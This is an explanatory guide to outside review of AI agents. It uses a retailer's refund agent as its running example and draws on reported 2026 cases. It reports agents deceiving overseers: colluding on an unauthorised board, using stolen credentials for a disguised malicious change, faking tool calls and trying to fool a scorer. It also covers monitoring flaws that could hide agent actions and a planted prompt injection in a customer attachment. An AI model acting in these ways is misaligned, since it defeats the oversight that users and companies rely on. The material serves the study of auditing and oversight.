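The team had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. To check for gaps, it drew 100 random messages from the agents' main message board and looked for the action that produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small parts, so the team put its actual coverage at a bit over 90%.

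This estimate covers only the main board. Agents also left messages elsewhere in the package store and on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within the store. METR's understanding was consistent with that figure, but METR didn't investigate it carefully.

#### Reliance on AI to read the transcripts

The three investigators had at most 18 person-days on site, far too little time to read all the transcripts. Many ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. At a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

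The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They then examined selected passages themselves. One of the analysis agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless-looking label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

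GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were using a model to examine what its own copies did. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. But they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

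#### What they could not establish

Several questions remained open at the end:

- The investigators couldn't rule out that agents had altered or deleted some records. Over 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes they found were small, obvious experiments.
- They didn't know why so many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or whether those agents would otherwise have managed to fool the scorer.
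- An OpenAI researcher told them that agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in some situations. That might explain why so many joined in, but the agreed scope didn't allow the team to pursue it.
- The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so the findings say nothing about whether the repairs work.

The Decoder reports that METR now wants outside researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would establish what the agents did, whether they deceived anyone and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, then try to trace the behaviour back to training. The August investigation made good progress on the agents' actions and reasoning but barely examined the role of training.

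If the retailer's assessor uses AI to read refund transcripts, the AI should run on a different model from the refund agent. The assessor should also personally read a random sample, including transcripts the AI didn't flag. Because an agent may produce a false record, the assessor should compare the transcripts with the payment ledger, which the agent can't edit.

### Whether six people can audit a laboratory

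When Anthropic announced its arrangement, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell replied that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. With the same access as employees, the six assessors would also receive as much material as employees, and he expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with it, leaving whatever they didn't reach unreviewed.

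The METR investigation supports him on incidents. Three people worked on site for six days, with a lot of computing, and still left important questions about a single week unanswered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and according to The Decoder it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If each took the same 18 person-days to investigate, a team of six working on nothing else would need 132 working days, or about six months. Most of those incidents were presumably much smaller than the Hugging Face attack, but the number of incidents will grow as companies run more agents.

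An assessor can answer other questions without reading everything. A random sample shows roughly how common a problem is, and the size of the sample matters far more than the size of the company. If a share *p* of all actions is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* actions contains no bad ones is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this comes to about 5%. An assessor who examines 300 randomly chosen refunds and finds nothing wrong can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are bad, whether the retailer paid 10,000 refunds that year or ten million. One person could check 300 refunds in 20 hours at four minutes each.

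This calculation assumes that the assessor recognises every bad refund. An assessor who recognises half of them can conclude only that fewer than about 2% of refunds are bad. A sample is also likely to miss rare, serious failures. If one refund in 10,000 is part of a serious fraud, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including one. A few people can therefore estimate how often the agent overpays, but they can't rule out that it has done serious harm.

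The sample also has to be random. For the first two visits, METR's team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a selection helps explain an attack but is little help in estimating how common the behaviour was. The team did not get a set meant to include every agent that had used the main board until the third visit. The retailer's assessor should likewise draw the sample from the payment ledger rather than accept transcripts the product team has chosen.

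A small team can also test the company's own reviewers and monitoring software, because it only has to find one reliable way past them to disprove a claim that the monitoring is sound. METR reports that in early 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks. They found new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden many of an agent's actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

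These results are good evidence that one or two capable outsiders can find faults that a large company has missed. They can't show how many faults remain. OpenAI said it had fixed the discovered faults that affected the safeguards it relies on in practice, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

Krell's objection therefore holds against any claim that six people have checked everything a company's agents do. It is much weaker against a team that samples actions and attacks the monitoring, because that team relies on the company's own reviewers for daily coverage and tests whether they provide it. If the company has no competent internal review, the outsiders have little to test and can't replace it. Krell's proposal to add assessors as models become more capable makes sense for incident investigations, where the work grows with the number of agents.

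In three weeks, two specialists can examine a few hundred of the retailer's refunds and try several tricks on the risk team, but they can't reconstruct every suspicious refund of the past year. The contract should specify which of these the retailer is buying.

### Why outsiders are better at later review

An outside party's main strengths take time to use. Its assessors can compare one company with another, question assumptions that employees have stopped noticing, and follow a pattern across hundreds of cases. These strengths don't help much when one customer is waiting to hear whether they will get 240 euros for a coffee machine. The assessors would have to ask customer service about the broken scanners, just as the risk team would, but asking would be harder from outside the company.

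METR's team had to go back to OpenAI twice before it had a reasonably complete set of transcripts. An outside party can work that way when it investigates after the event, but if it had to approve each payment, it would either delay every one until its questions were answered or eventually stop asking them.

Approving actions would also compromise the assessor's independence. If the specialists had approved refunds in February, they would partly be judging their own decisions in their March report. The risk team avoids writing the agent's instructions for the same reason.

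Reviewing actions afterwards also lets the retailer prepare the records before sharing them with an outside assessor. It can copy only the relevant transcripts, remove customers' names and bank details where the assessor doesn't need them, and withdraw access when the work is finished. Someone who approves live refunds, by contrast, needs access to current orders and payment records all day.

Outside parties can still usefully review a decision in advance if it can wait. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, judging each model as a whole over a longer period. The retailer could similarly ask its assessors to examine a new version of the refund agent before it goes live, or a proposal to let the agent pay business customers.

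Contracted reviewers can approve individual refunds before they are paid if the rules are clear and the records are on the screen. A night shift might approve claims that pass every listed check and refuse those that plainly fail one. It should hold the rest until morning, when someone at the retailer can answer questions. If the contractors hold more than a small share of cases, either the written policy leaves out too much of what the customer-service manager knows or the review of these refunds should not have been outsourced.

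## What outside reviewers may see and publish

The two specialists the retailer might hire for three weeks ask for 300 refund transcripts, the matching payment records and last year's prompts. The product team could export everything in an afternoon, but someone should first read a few transcripts in full, because the transcripts contain information nobody planned to share.

Transcripts from a shop's customer service agent can contain many kinds of sensitive information. One customer gives her address and mentions that she missed the courier because she was in hospital. Another pastes in his full card number and security code. When the agent looks up an order, the shop's system returns the customer's whole purchase history, including a pregnancy test. An error message includes the password the agent uses for the payment system. The prompt includes the amount below which the agent pays without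 checking, which would help a fraudster. An employee has copied the company lawyer's advice about an angry customer into the case notes, and a business customer has attached a supplier's confidential price list. A coding agent's transcripts would also contain source code on almost every page.

The retailer and the specialists need a confidentiality agreement, but the customer, the lawyer and the supplier haven't signed it, and the retailer has separate duties to each of them.

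### Duties that come with sharing

Under the GDPR, the retailer is the "controller" of its customers' data because it decides why and how the data is processed. A contractor who decides refunds on the retailer's instructions is a "processor". Article 28 requires a written contract under which the processor follows documented instructions, binds its staff to confidentiality, protects the data, and deletes or returns it when the work ends. The processor also needs the retailer's authorisation before bringing in another processor, so a contracted reviewer who pastes a case into a chatbot has probably broken the contract. If data leaks, the processor must tell the retailer without undue delay. The retailer then generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

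An independent assessor that chooses which records to examine for its own purposes and publishes its own conclusions may itself be a controller rather than a processor. The retailer then needs a legal basis for disclosing the data, and the assessor owes duties directly to the customers. The two sides should settle the assessor's role before the first export. Writing "processor" in the contract isn't enough, because their legal roles depend on what each of them actually decides. If the reviewers work outside the European Economic Area (EEA), even reading the records remotely can count as an international transfer, which needs its own safeguards.

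Professional secrecy rules can be stricter. Suppose the retailer also runs a pharmacy in Germany. Section 203 of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence for pharmacists, doctors and lawyers to reveal their clients' secrets without authority. Since 2017 they have been allowed to involve outside service providers where the work requires it, but they must bind those providers to secrecy. In the United States, a company that voluntarily shows its lawyer's advice to an outsider generally loses the right to withhold it in court, so the retailer should remove any legal advice before anyone outside the company sees the transcript.

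Contracts add further limits. The supplier's price list may be subject to a nondisclosure agreement that doesn't mention reviewers. The card industry's security standard forbids merchants to keep a card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment, so the code in the chat shouldn't be in the retailer's records. The retailer could also lose legal protection for its own trade secrets, because EU law protects a trade secret only if its holder took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

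### Five protections, in order

The easiest way to protect the data is to send less of it. If the specialists want to know whether the agent opens the courier's record before it pays, they can check a list of its tool calls without seeing any customer messages. If they want to know how often it overpays, they need only a random sample of the year's records.

The retailer then redacts what remains, which has its own drawbacks. It can then let reviewers read the records in a controlled environment, on the retailer's equipment and without downloading them. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in summer 2026, OpenAI staff accompanied their researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises, according to CNA. For the most sensitive material, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing it to only some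 of the auditors, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. It also suggests having an AI system summarise what the company can't share directly. The auditors would then depend on the summary's accuracy, and METR's analysis agents made serious mistakes when they summarised transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

The fourth protection is a log of who opened which record and when. It works only if someone reads it and follows up on anything unusual, such as an assessor with a sample of 300 opening 4,000 transcripts. The last protection is to limit what leaves the environment, for example by checking the assessors' notes for customers' names. The retailer could also use this check to remove embarrassing findings, so the contract has to specify what it may remove.

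Reviewers can also lose data to attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen its key to public AI models and later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. A firm that reviews agents for five retailers may be a more attractive target than any one of them, so each retailer should ask how the firm stores its notes and when it deletes them.

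### One refund transcript, redacted

Suppose Mara Lindqvist tells the agent that a vacuum cleaner never arrived, and the agent refunds the full price of 310 euros. The table shows what an assessor would see in the original record, in a version with the personal details blanked out, and in a version with those details replaced by consistent labels.

| Record | Original | Blanked out | Consistent labels |
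|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Mara Lindqvist, 14 Harbour Street, flat 3, paid with card ending 9026 | [name], [address], paid with [card] | Person A, Address A, paid with Card A |
| Courier's record | J. Brandt signed at 14 Harbour Street, flat 8, on 4 March | [name] signed at [address] on 4 March | Person B signed at Address B on 4 March |
| Customer's message | In hospital from 3 to 6 March | [health information] | Away from 3 to 6 March |
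| Attachment | Hospital letter, with a line at the foot telling the agent to skip the identity check | [attachment] | [attachment] |
| Refund | 310 euros to card ending 4471, added on 7 March | 310 euros to [card] | 310 euros to Card B, added on 7 March |

An assessor can see from the original that a neighbour signed for the parcel, which supports the customer's story. She can also see that the money went to a new card after somebody slipped the agent an instruction. The customer may well be owed a refund, but the agent shouldn't have paid it to that card without checking who was asking.

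The blanked version still shows the amount, the date of the signature and the order of the agent's steps. The assessor can no longer judge:

- whether the customer signed for the parcel herself
- whether the courier went to the right door
- whether the customer's absence covers the delivery date
- whether the money went back to the card that paid for the order
- whether anyone tried to manipulate the agent.

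She would probably conclude, wrongly, that the agent ignored a signature and paid the refund anyway, and she would miss the real fault.

With consistent labels, the reviewer can again make the first, second and fourth judgements, and replacing "in hospital" with "away" makes the third possible too. The labels don't show whether Address B is across the hall or across the country, and if the courier had typed "M. Lindquist", simple software would have labelled her as a different person. The retailer can add notes such as "same building, different flat" or "similar surname". The reviewer still can't see the attachment, so the software should scan its text before removing it and report that it contained an instruction to the agent.

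If the labels stay the same across all 300 transcripts, the assessor can notice forty refunds to one card. But consistent labels also link more records to Person A, which makes it easier to work out who she is. The retailer might therefore keep the same labels for payment cards throughout and use new labels for names in each transcript.

Labelled data usually remain personal data for the retailer, which holds the key to the labels. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that such data aren't automatically personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people. The retailer must still tell its customers who receives their data, because the court assessed that duty from the perspective of the organisation that collected the data.

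Before the specialists arrive, the risk team can test the redaction by judging 20 redacted transcripts and then the originals. If the team's verdict changes on five, the redaction removes too much.

### Model providers as reviewers

The retailer's model provider is already an outside reviewer. The retailer's agent sends it the prompt and the conversation at every step, and the provider's software checks them for misuse such as fraud or malware. At some providers, people may then read what the software flags. The following terms come from the providers' documentation up to early 2026. Providers revise them often, so the retailer should check the version in its own contract.

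| | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's API | Microsoft's Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual storage | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring |
| Longer storage | Where the law requires it | Up to two years for flagged content and seven for classifier scores | Where the customer uses features that store data |
| Who may read flagged content | Authorised employees, and specialist contractors under confidentiality duties | Designated trust-and-safety staff who need it for their work | Authorised Microsoft employees on secured workstations, with a manager's approval; staff in the EEA for systems deployed there |
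| How to opt out | Apply for modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention | Agree on zero data retention | Apply for modified abuse monitoring |

A customer can opt out only if the provider approves the request. Who may read the traffic also depends on where the retailer buys the model. If it uses an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft's staff, not OpenAI's, review the flagged traffic.

A court can also override the storage periods. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation lasted until late September and covered ordinary API customers, but not those with zero data retention.

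A provider's reviewers enforce the provider's usage rules. An agent that refunds 310 euros to the wrong card may not have broken any of them, so the retailer can't count on the provider to notice the error.

### The voice-assistant recordings of 2019

Customers can react badly when they learn that strangers have reviewed their data. In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world, including contractors, to help improve its Alexa assistant by listening to recordings. In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than a thousand recordings from a contractor who worked on Google's assistant. In 153 of them, nobody had said the phrase that was supposed to start the recording. Later that month, a contractor told *The Guardian* that people who graded Apple's Siri regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex.

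The companies had disclosed in general terms that they used recordings to improve their products, but few customers would have understood that people listened to them. Apple said that reviewers heard less than 1% of daily activations and that the recordings weren't linked to users' Apple accounts. But removing the account name gives limited protection when the speaker says an address aloud, and VRT's reporters found some of the people they had heard.

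Apple suspended the programme in August 2019 and apologised. When it resumed, only users who had opted in took part, and Apple employees, rather than contractors, listened to the recordings. Google paused human review in the EU, where Hamburg's data-protection authority had opened proceedings, and later said users would have to confirm their choice before review resumed. Amazon added a setting that let customers exclude their recordings from human review.

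Refund transcripts are less intimate than recordings from a bedroom, but customers write freely in them too. The retailer should say plainly in its chat window that people, including some at other companies, may read the conversation.

### What zero data retention prevents a provider from noticing

Under zero data retention, the model provider agrees not to store a customer's inputs and outputs. Its software can still check each request as it arrives. Agents usually resend the whole conversation with every request, so a classifier may also be able to check how the session developed. But the provider can't compare that session with earlier ones, because it hasn't stored them.

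Suppose a fraudster opens ten chats with the refund agent over a week. In one he asks which photographs the agent accepts as proof, in another how soon he can use a new card, and so on until he knows every rule. Each chat looks like an ordinary customer's. A provider could connect the chats only if it had stored the transcripts. Without them, it also couldn't have a person read an alert in context, or search last month's traffic after learning of a new way to manipulate its model.

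Zero-data-retention agreements can have exceptions. As of early 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code allowed Anthropic to keep a session flagged for a policy violation for up to two years, even under such an agreement. OpenAI's documentation included a rare exception for some image and file inputs. Providers also have reason to grant these agreements mainly to customers they trust.

The agreement doesn't stop the retailer from keeping its own transcripts. If it accepts zero data retention and also deletes its own records after a day to save on storage, nobody will be able to connect the fraudster's ten chats.

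### The "auditor in a box"

A design published in July 2026 tries to keep records available for review without letting any person read them. A language model examines them inside isolated hardware and releases only an answer that both sides agreed on in advance. For the retailer and an outside assessor, it would work like this:

1. They write a plan that lists the inputs, the code, the instructions for the model, the questions the assessor may ask and the form of the answer. Both sign it.
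2. The program starts inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The hardware signs a measurement of the program it loaded. Either side can compare this with the published code, and any change to the code changes the measurement.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes one of them. The retailer uses it to encrypt each transcript for the audit. Only the program inside the box holds the other key, which decrypts them.
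4. At review time, the signed plan, the encrypted transcripts and the assessor's question go into the box. The program rejects a question outside the plan. Otherwise, it decrypts the transcripts and has an open model, whose internal parameters both sides can inspect, answer it.
5. Ordinary code, not the model, releases the answer in the agreed form, which could be a single yes or no.

The question might be "Did more than three refunds go to the same card this week?" If the retailer thinks a yes is wrong, it can appeal. It might correct a data error and rerun the check, or propose a second question whose answer would explain the first, such as whether the card belongs to a school that bought 30 tablets. The box evaluates this evidence too, so the appeal doesn't reveal the transcripts. Because appeals make false alarms easier to clear up, the designers would make the check more sensitive and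 accept more false alarms.

For model providers, the designers propose a version called "ZDR-lite", in which the provider stores customers' conversations in encrypted form and can search them only for agreed kinds of misuse. The provider could then connect the fraudster's ten chats, if the plan covered such a search. The designers acknowledge that this is no longer zero retention, since the records exist and a security failure could expose them.

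#### How much one bit reveals

A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, so a weekly answer releases at most 52 bits in 52 weeks. That is very little next to a transcript of several thousand words, but it isn't nothing. A 16-digit card number ends in a check digit that follows from the others, so it has at most 15 free digits, and

log₂(10¹⁵) ≈ 49.8 bits.

A rigged plan could therefore leak one complete card number in a year. The limit also assumes that the assessor receives nothing else. If she can distinguish "yes", "no" and "question rejected", each weekly response can carry log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits, for a total of 82 bits a year.

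The limit also makes the answer less useful. From a "yes", the assessor learns that some card received too many refunds, but not which card, who approved the refunds or whether the agent was at fault. Somebody still has to read the transcripts to find out. The box works better for repeated checks on a known problem than for finding unknown ones.

#### Weaknesses and state of the prototype

Researchers have found attacks that extract secrets from trusted hardware, so the design is only as secure as the chip. The model is another weak point because it is open. A dishonest company can run its own copy, test texts until one makes the model overlook a problem, and then plant that text in the records. The designers suggest choosing at random among several models and letting each side add a filter that the other can't inspect. Even a capable model may lack the background to answer. It wouldn't know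 about the broken scanners in one district unless someone had put this into the records.

The box also can't prove that the retailer supplied every transcript. If the product team leaves out those from a second refund agent, the answer can be correct and still mislead. The designers propose that an assessor with wider access return regularly to check that the records still come from the live system and to look for new questions. The box would therefore save the assessor some work between visits but wouldn't replace her.

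The published prototype runs example plans from start to finish on real isolated hardware. But anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and see each side's data, a restart may erase the plans, and nobody with a motive to break the system has seriously tested it. The retailer shouldn't put customers' records into it yet.

### What assessors may publish

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that by autumn 2026, researchers and evaluators worried that AI companies could influence outside reviews by limiting publication and controlling information. The companies feared that evaluators might pass their secrets to rivals. The terms they settled on differed in each assessment. The table combines terms from CNA's reports, from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and from Mowshowitz, who quotes Apollo's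 announcement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | METR's own assessments, without prior approval | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limits | A broad summary of a 61-page internal report |
| What the company may have removed | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged legal information and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Sensitive information |
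| What the assessor may say about removals | What kind of material is missing and whether the removal was justified | How the removals affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Nothing independently |

Anthropic gives METR more freedom than its other assessors, according to UA.News, which describes three levels. Assessors at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only assessor at the top level.

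METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. Their terms were the least useful to readers, who can't tell from a summary whether a missing passage contained a password or the most serious finding. The Apollo terms are better, but OpenAI can still ask for the evidence behind a conclusion to be removed. Apollo could then explain the omission, but readers would have to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

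#### Judging a redaction

An outside reviewer can usefully check what a company removes from a report before publishing it, as METR has done since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had written a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work or that of others, and it gave METR both the full text and the version for publication. METR assessed the removals by their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found that the removals were reasonable and concerned details such as how Anthropic filters training data. Anthropic had marked each removal in place, so readers knew that nothing was missing elsewhere.

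METR objected in part to one removal, in which Anthropic cut its own evidence that the newer model wasn't dramatically more capable than an older one. Some of METR's conclusions relied on that evidence. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a short description of what it had shared. For its 2026 assessment of four companies, METR gave a general assurance that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

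METR couldn't give such an assurance about its later investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, according to METR, some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk had been removed, including its analysis of what might slow the acceleration. The redactions may have been justified, but outsiders can't check an important part of the argument. When the public receives a shortened report, Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full one to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Then at least someone besides the assessor and the managers under review can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

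The retailer has less to keep secret than an AI company, but it wouldn't want its assessors to publish a working method for getting false refunds. Its contract could let it delay publication of such details until the product team has fixed the fault, up to a limit of perhaps 90 days. The board should get the full report on the first day.

#### Statements by employees

Assessors also talk to staff, because documents don't cover every question. Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

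Such a rule makes sense because an engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But it also gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest to find elsewhere. Suppose one of the retailer's employees tells the specialists that her manager asked her to approve every refund in the last week of the quarter. If he asked in person, there is no document to confirm it. The specialists could still compare that week's approval rate with other weeks, but they could publish her statement only if the retailer attested to it. She also has to trust that she won't lose her job for talking to them.

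### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had all spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

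Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces the company's first statement, in which OpenAI accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they objected publicly, OpenAI added on 9 October that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It also said that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns and would continue to work with outside assessors. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints that statement, which doesn't identify the information or the breach.

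The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but said so only orally and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its secrets. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

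According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, a news site published a claim about the design of OpenAI's latest model in September, before the dismissals. OpenAI's investigators suspected the leak had come through Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had contracted for the Hugging Face investigation. They asked to see the three employees' phones and found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the site, and the three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. OpenAI told the newspaper it hadn't approved Signal for this purpose, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself.

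Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026) explains that OpenAI's January 2026 policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation for those raised in good faith and lets employees go to the authorities without telling the company first. The policy also lists the mishandling of restricted data as a violation. It doesn't settle the dispute, because nobody outside OpenAI can say which part applies without knowing what the employees shared, with whom and under what permission. The company may have evidence that it can't properly publish, or it may have used a weak case to remove critics, and the public record doesn't firmly support either conclusion.

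The dispute affects other employees regardless of who is right. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. If employees are afraid to talk, an outside assessor will learn mostly what is already in the files. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers said they had acted within the working norms of the time and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

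As Hindustan Times describes it, Anthropic's agreement with METR is clearer on this point. Employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. The retailer could write a one-page version of its own before the specialists arrive. Employees would be free to discuss any refund, rule or instruction with them, through the company's chat system or in a private meeting, without a manager's permission. They could not hand over passwords, full card numbers or the lawyer's advice. An employee who is unsure could ask a named person in the legal department, who would answer in writing, and nobody would discipline her for an honest mistake that she reports.

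## Who appoints and pays the reviewer

A retailer's product team has chosen two outside specialists to review its AI agent. The head of product met one of them at a conference, and their fee will come out of his budget. His team also drafted the question they will answer, which is whether the agent follows the written refund policy. The team therefore decides who reviews its agent, pays them and sets what they examine, even though the specialists work for another company and own no shares in the retailer.

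### Channels of influence

The choice of reviewer can bias the result even if every candidate is honest. Some firms are stricter than others, and a product team that interviews several will probably prefer the one that seems most lenient toward its agent. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that experts see this as a threat to independence.

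The fee does the most harm when it depends on the result, such as a bonus if the agent passes. A flat fee can also do harm if it's too low to pay for the work, because the reviewer has to skip some of it.

The hope of renewal often influences the firm more than the fee. If the retailer renews the contract each year with probability *r*, the firm can expect 1/(1 − *r*) years of work on average. Suppose the firm makes a profit of 20,000 euros a year. If it writes friendly reports and has a 90% chance of renewal, it can expect ten years of work, worth 200,000 euros. If critical reports reduce the chance to 50%, it can expect two years, worth 40,000 euros. A single three-year contract that the retailer can neither renew nor end early is worth 60,000 euros whatever the reports contain.

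A reviewer can earn more from other work for a client than from the review itself. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. Koivula and Tlaie blame the consulting fees for Andersen's failure to act on signs of fraud. The audit fee alone might have been enough to keep Andersen from acting, but the consulting roughly doubled the income it stood to lose.

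Koivula and Tlaie also point to assessors' personal interests. Some assessors used to work for AI companies and hold shares they can't sell yet. Others may later want a job at a company they have assessed. A specialist who hopes to become the retailer's next head of AI has a reason to please the people who would hire her.

Readers can easily miss the influence of whoever sets the question, because every sentence in the report can be true. If the refund policy itself lets customers claim twice for the same parcel, the specialists can correctly report that the agent follows the policy. A narrow question can also be legitimate. METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, could speed up AI research. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR stated that its summary did not assess whether the model keeps to its intended goals.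 Someone who knows only that METR assessed the model might assume that the summary covered this too.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these arrangements change what auditors report comes from factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Under the usual system, each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

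This system had several protections on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost up to about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator from 2009. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the usual system, and a random draw put the other half under new rules:

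- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

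The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust from the boiler chimney), but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. Auditors seem to have favoured figures that would pass without looking too good. The next table shows the share of readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

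| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned them than at plants that had hired them. The difference therefore can't be explained just by more honest firms joining the experiment.

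Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think these plants expected the regulator to receive more accurate reports. The regulator had punished plants before, cutting off the water or electricity of about one in ten in the year before the experiment.

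The researchers tested the changes together, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. They found some non-randomised evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if there were no repeat checks, and auditors who weren't randomly assigned would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

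### Which parts the retailer could copy

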